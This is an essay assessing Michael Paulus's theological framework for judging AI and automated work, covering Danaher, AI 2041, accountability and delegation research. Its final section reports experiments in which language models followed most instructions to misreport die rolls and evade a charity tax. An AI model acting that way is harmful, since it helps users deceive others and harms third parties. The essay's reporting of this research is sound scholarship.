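Paulus gives human work a high purpose, which makes the place of artificial agents matter more. In a Patheos post about why people work, he starts with the English novelist and essayist Dorothy L. Sayers, who during the Second World War urged people to ask of their work "is it good?" instead of "will it pay?". She believed that God created people to serve him and one another through work, so they live to work rather than merely working to live. Paulus admits that this can seem idealistic. He also draws on the theologian Miroslav Volf, who bases the meaning of work on new creation,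 the transformed world that work leads toward. Paulus accepts both views and concludes that people were made to work and to take part in new creation by working.

The two ideas lead to different conclusions when a machine can do the job. If people were created to work, a machine that takes over their work deprives them of something, however good the results. But if work matters because it helps to renew the world, the results matter more, and a machine might produce them. Paulus's hopes for AI fit the second idea better, while his worries about idle humans fit the first. He never says which should take priority when they conflict.

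In *Automation and Apocalypse*, Paulus (2022) compares three visions of the future of work. The first is Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel *Player Piano*, in which automation ends meaningful work and makes most people nearly obsolete. Paulus thinks Vonnegut shows the value of human work but doubts that people can preserve it. The novel's ending supports this reading, since the rebels smash the machines but soon start repairing them. The other two visions come from the book of Revelation and the philosopher John Danaher, who welcomes the obsolescence that Vonnegut dreaded.

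### Danaher's case against jobs

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher calls human obsolescence "imminent" and regards it as "an opportunity for optimism". According to Paulus's summary on Patheos, Danaher argues that machines can take over all the work people do for economic benefit, whether physical, intellectual or emotional. He also argues that they should, because paid work is insecure, unequal, oppressive and unsatisfying for most people, and its structure makes it very hard to reform.

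Danaher does not want to automate everything. According to IEET's *automation and utopia is now available*, he warns that automating life outside work can undermine achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. Paulus has similar fears. Danaher considers merging humans with machines but doubts it would be practical or desirable. He instead proposes a "virtual utopia", where people would find meaning in games and in crafts they practise for their own sake. He and Paulus disagree mainly about whether people can give up paid work and keep the rest of a good life.

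One practical reply from Paulus is to repair the economic system people know rather than build a new one with new kinds of corruption. He points out that reformers have already ended many of the horrors of work, and he expects AI to help with others. As insecurity and oppression decline, more people might come to work for love of the work, as Sayers imagined. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Danaher's claim that the structure resists reform. Paulus's own account of Amazon shows a company using automation to make work less secure. Scherz and Green also give reason for doubt by noting that email spared people the labour of typing and posting letters but produced more messages to answer.

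His other reply is stronger. He asks whether people could flourish without purposeful work, meaning work with "instrumental value", which is useful for something beyond itself. A craft practised inside a game may demand great skill, but nobody depends on the result. A character in Čapek's play about robots similarly protests that there was "something good in the act of serving". If people need to be of use to others, even a pleasant life of games would lack something. But parents and volunteers do useful work unpaid, so Paulus gives a better reason to preserve useful work than to preserve jobs.

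### Creativity, care, curiosity and contemplation

In 2019, Paulus suggested that some work "cannot or should not be automated", namely work that requires creativity, care, curiosity and contemplation. He did not say which of the four cannot be automated and which merely should not be.

It has mostly failed as a list of things machines cannot do. AI systems write songs and essays on request. AlphaFold, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, helps scientists study diseases, and newer models carry out long stretches of research. Paulus himself has a good name for the problem with relying on such a list. In the lecture he criticises *AI 2041*, a 2021 book of stories and essays by Chen Qiufan and Kai-Fu Lee, for leaving people with "worker of the gaps" jobs, which last only until AI can do them.

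The list works better as a guide to what people should keep doing themselves. Contemplation has no product that a machine could supply in its place. A curious person can get an answer from a machine, but she still has to understand it. Having a machine write a song doesn't give her the experience of writing it herself. None of this guarantees that anyone will pay her to think, study or compose, and it could all be true in Danaher's world without jobs.

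Care is a harder case because it serves the person who receives it as well as the person who gives it. Scherz and Green's model of human agency is the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and they argue that love takes time and that efficiency is the wrong standard for a relationship. Yet a frail man who falls at night while alone is better off with a machine that notices and calls for help. A machine may also lift him more safely than a tired nurse could. But if Scherz and Green are right, it cannot provide another person who has chosen to be there. That is a reason to keep people in care work even where machines do the individual tasks well, but keeping them makes care more expensive, and Paulus does not say who should pay.

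## How does he say AI should be judged, and who answers for it?

Whether hospitals keep human carers depends on what people decide to build, buy and pay for, and Paulus insists that they have a choice. In the nine and a half theses about technology that he posted on Patheos in 2019, he wrote that technologies are "neither inevitable nor neutral". They are not inevitable because people could design and use them differently, and they are not neutral because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. Paulus therefore holds both designers and users responsible. If a technology were inevitable, nobody would be responsible for it, and if it were neutral, only its users would be.

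He linked each group to an earlier post. For designers he chose *A 12-Step Program for Technological Dystopianism* (2018), about thirteen technology pioneers who had told *New York Magazine* how the web "broke the world". They had lost their utopian hopes, and their regrets came after the damage. For users he chose *The Consolations and Desolations of Technology* (2018), which recalls how Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, learned to notice which experiences increased his faith, hope and love and which left him without them.

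Two groups are missing. One is the organisations, such as hospitals and employers, that buy many of these systems and decide what to use them for. The other is the people who neither design a system nor choose to use it but have to live with its results, such as the workers whom Amazon's systems fired by mistake. These people are the most likely to want an explanation.

### Refuse it, put up with it or redesign it

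Paulus told AI and Faith that people can respond to a technology in three ways. They can reject it, for example by quitting a social media platform because it harms them and society. They can accept it reluctantly, staying on the platform because they value the connections they make there. Or they can adopt a stance of "proactive design", which means recognising AI's downsides while working toward uses that help people flourish.

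Paulus prefers the third response, designing, because a designer treats a platform as unfinished, while quitting it or staying reluctantly leaves it as it was. He also wants people to discuss what human life is for and agree on where their society should go before asking which technologies would help. This fits his belief that human work can take part in new creation.

But most people cannot redesign the technologies they use. A user can close her account but has no say in how the platform ranks its posts. Paulus partly allows for this by placing proactive design at a "more macro level", where institutions act. He works at that level himself, since a library dean helps decide what a university adopts. He told Hays that librarians have a "unique role and responsibility" in shaping information technologies.

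He also gives refusal less weight than it has in Revelation. In chapter 18, a voice from heaven tells God's people to come out of Babylon before it falls, which is a call to leave the city rather than redesign it. If enough people leave a platform, its owners may have to change it.

### Letters to seven churches

Near the beginning of Revelation, Christ dictates letters to the seven churches and judges each by its works. In the 2022 lecture, Paulus says some of the letters commend people for doing good in their cities or console those who suffer for it. Others criticise people whose works are complicit with evil powers, or chastise the complacent, whose works are worthless.

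The Christians charged with complicity did not govern the Roman Empire, but some of them went along with its practices. By the same principle, people who benefit from an exploitative AI system may share responsibility for it even if they did not design it or use it directly. Christ also tells the church at Thyatira that he will repay each of its members according to their works, so individuals remain responsible for what they do as part of a group.

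The letters are warnings to readers who still have time to change. Paulus likewise cares more about correcting bad systems than about punishing anyone. But the judge in Revelation already knows what everyone has done, which no human community does. People judging an AI system have to find out what it has done, and the company that runs it often holds the records.

Paulus thinks communities need formative practices to be able to judge and resist AI. His Christian examples are worship and instruction, which people do together, and prayer and service, which they can do alone. People who repeat these practices train themselves to hope, believe and love, and so to notice when a system is directing their attention elsewhere. He regards such practices as part of technology, which *Material and Formative Technologies* (2019) describes as covering tools, techniques and culture. In his theses, he urged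 people to upgrade their formative technologies along with their material ones. In *A Framework for Digital Wisdom in Higher Education*, he combined these practices with theological principles and cultural criticism.

Paulus expects non-Christians to do this work too. He cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who studies how software can reinforce racism, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who sees a widening gap between humanity's technological power and its moral wisdom. Vallor called for new institutions to close the gap, and Paulus offers AI and Faith as one example.

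Revelation gives a reason not to expect too much of formative practices. All seven churches it addresses were communities of worship, yet Christ rebukes five of them. Those five had at least some of the right habits but still needed someone else to tell them what they had missed.

### The apocalyptic scorecard

Near the end of the lecture, Paulus turns his history and his reading of Revelation into an "apocalyptic scorecard" of five sets of questions for assessing real and imagined AI. Three of the sets concern the gains he credits to the earlier information revolutions. He gives no model answers, but it is easy to see how a school considering buying an AI tutor might answer the questions.

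Under reflective attention, he asks what ultimate hopes and goals people have for the system. He wants those goals to have survived criticism and to come from many kinds of people, who can keep reflecting on and revising them, alone and together. A school would do well here if teachers, parents and pupils agreed on what the tutor was for and regularly revisited that question. It would do badly if the vendor had set a goal such as maximizing minutes of use and nobody at the school had discussed it.

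Structural agency concerns what people gain by acting together, and whether they keep adjusting the system so that it enhances rather than inhibits human agency. Paulus uses the librarian's word "curated" for this continual care. In a good arrangement, teachers could overrule the tutor and get its mistakes fixed for every class. In a bad one, a teacher who saw that the tutor had put a child in the wrong group might have nobody to tell.

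The questions about knowledge augmentation are whether people are growing in knowledge and seeking wisdom, and whether the system helps them. The high-school trial that Fan reviewed suggests the answer can depend on whether the tutor gives hints or solutions. A school could find out whether its pupils were learning only by testing them without the tutor.

Paulus's ethical foundation for judging AI systems is whether they advance political, economic and social justice and peace. An AI tutor might do so if it reached children whose families could never pay for private lessons. It would not if rich schools used it to supplement teachers while poor schools used it to replace them.

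Under reformation, Paulus asks which formative practices accompany the system and shape people's attention and agency "with, against, and beyond" it. He also asks how people can reject, reform or resist the system when it fails. A careful school would keep some lessons free of the tutor and sign a contract that it could end. Otherwise, it might find after a few years that none of its teachers could run the course without the tutor.

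Paulus's scorecard has no scores. If the tutor teaches very well but the company that makes it underpays the workers who prepare its data, he gives no weights for comparing the two facts and no threshold below which a system fails. He could reasonably answer that he wrote the questions to start a discussion, and that a number would let people end it too soon. But he also says that Revelation can affirm an "ethical minimum", which is a threshold. His question about justice and peace can't serve as that minimum, because plenty of harmless software advances neither. A better minimum would be that a system must not exploit people, however useful it is. Revelation supports treating that as a veto, since it doesn't excuse Rome's exploitation because of Rome's prosperity.

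### Ten stories about 2041

Paulus applies the scorecard to *AI 2041*, a book of ten stories by the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, with commentary on the technology by Kai-Fu Lee, an AI expert and entrepreneur. Lee predicts "a radiant future for humanity" and claims that in every story human qualities, including "our faith in human agency", saved the day. Paulus doubts this and gives reasons from three of his five areas.

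Paulus finds little reflective attention in the stories, and only among isolated individuals. In "The Golden Elephant", an insurance app uses biased data to steer a young woman away from a relationship. In "Gods Behind the Masks", deepfakes trap a character in a world of deception. Paulus thinks the qualities Lee and Chen value would not last long in such conditions, because people would fall back into automatic behaviour.

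Paulus criticizes structural agency because people outsource more and more responsibility to AI and lose direct contact with one another and the world. In "The Job Savior", people struggle to find meaning and dignity as machines take over their work. "Isle of Happiness" is about how AI might help people fulfil their higher needs, but even there Paulus finds no shared place for thinking about ethics or planning ahead. He compares this world to Babel. Lee concedes that a universal age of plenty would need an "improbable shift for corporations" and an "unlikely cooperation of nations".

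In discussing knowledge, Paulus, who is a librarian, points out that the book has no libraries. In it, printed books matter only after digital society has collapsed, and education is mostly about getting whatever jobs are left. In "Twin Sparrows", estranged twins compare themselves to two frogs that have each built a well and can see only a small piece of sky. They see more when they connect their wells. Paulus likes the image but asks what would connect other people's wells.

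Paulus is a little unfair to "The Golden Elephant" because he leaves out the human agency in it. According to a summary on tianpan.co, nobody programmed the app to consider caste. It learned from the data that a relationship with Sahej, who comes from a lower caste, was associated with higher risks. The young woman, Nayana, learns this from Sahej and decides to see him despite the social and economic consequences. Paulus's broader point still holds, though, because Nayana rebels alone and her choice does nothing to fix the app for the next couple.

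Paulus also makes Lee sound more complacent than others found him. "Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures", a 2021 review of the book in *The World of Chinese*, credits Lee with balancing optimism with warnings about economic and ethical complications. Paulus and Lee see many of the same dangers, and disagree mainly about whether good individuals are enough to deal with them.

Fiction is an easy test for the scorecard. A short story can leave out libraries simply because the plot doesn't need them. A real company has documents, customers and former employees, and it can dispute the scorecard's answers. In the lecture, Paulus does not score any working system, not even Amazon's, although his 2023 book has a chapter called "Assessing Real and Imagined AI".

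### Who has to answer?

Paulus asks whether systems are "continuously curated" and how they "may be rejected, reformed, or resisted", but he does not ask who must do these things or who must answer to the person harmed. If the app in "The Golden Elephant" belonged to a real insurer, Sahej would want to know whom to complain to. Nobody wrote a rule against him, but someone at the company chose to have the software minimise risk, and someone failed to check how it was doing so. The scorecard would reveal the injustice but would not identify either of them.

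His vocabulary may make this harder. Timaite and Castelle, in their paper for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, argue that agency is meaningless without accountability. Treating someone as an agent means praising or blaming her for what she does, recognising her right to do it and holding her to her duties. They doubt that the AI agents of 2025 qualify, because blaming a model that cannot keep learning achieves little and its explanations of its own outputs are unreliable. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

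They warn that companies have a reason to call their products agents anyway, because the word can shift blame from the company to the software. They call the use of legal personhood for this purpose "agency washing". An essay on AIhub similarly argues against describing a system's independence as moral agency. It adds that European law has weakened just as companies deploy more agents, because the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and moved to delay much of its AI Act's enforcement.

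Paulus's factory example includes the business and the people involved, so anyone who follows him cannot blame only the AI, even though he writes about artificial agents that may be "condemned" or "glorified". A company looking for someone else to blame might find that language convenient.

But looking at the whole system creates another problem, because designers, managers, users and regulators who have all contributed to a harm can each blame the others. Timaite and Castelle propose licensing as a remedy. Society would permit a system to act within limits, make sure that somebody was accountable for it, and withdraw the permission if things went wrong. California has already granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars. The school with the AI tutor could do something similar by naming, before the first lesson, the person who must explain its mistakes to parents and has the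 power to switch it off.

### Do people cheat more when they delegate?

Failing to name who is responsible matters more if delegating makes people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments run after Paulus's 2022 lecture and reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

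Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. When they wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it is a two, report a six", about 75% were honest. When they chose among three sets of example data to train the program, about half were honest. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same percentages among those who did.

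The dial makes the comparison slightly uneven, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. People cheated most when they could ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. The insurer in "The Golden Elephant" does much the same when it asks for low risk and leaves the method to the software.

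This is good evidence for Paulus's claim that technologies are not neutral. The task and the payment stayed the same, yet among the people who delegated, honesty ranged from about 75% to about 15% depending on the interface. It is weaker evidence for his fear that people will lose capacities, because participants could still tell a true report from a false one, even though they could set the dial without thinking about the difference.

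In later studies, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for either a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, and the difference was small in a second task, where they could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. People obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while the models obeyed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Most of the models still cheated on the die rolls after a general reminder about fairness. An explicit ban added to the end of the user's message prevented cheating best.

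GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models, so current models may not obey at the same rates. The results from the first two studies are less dated because they depend on people and a very simple program, but they may not apply to every kind of task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

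After trying the tasks both ways, 74% of participants in the language-model studies said they would rather do them themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. Paulus's scorecard has a question about how to reject a system once it has failed, but none about whether a person may decline to use it.
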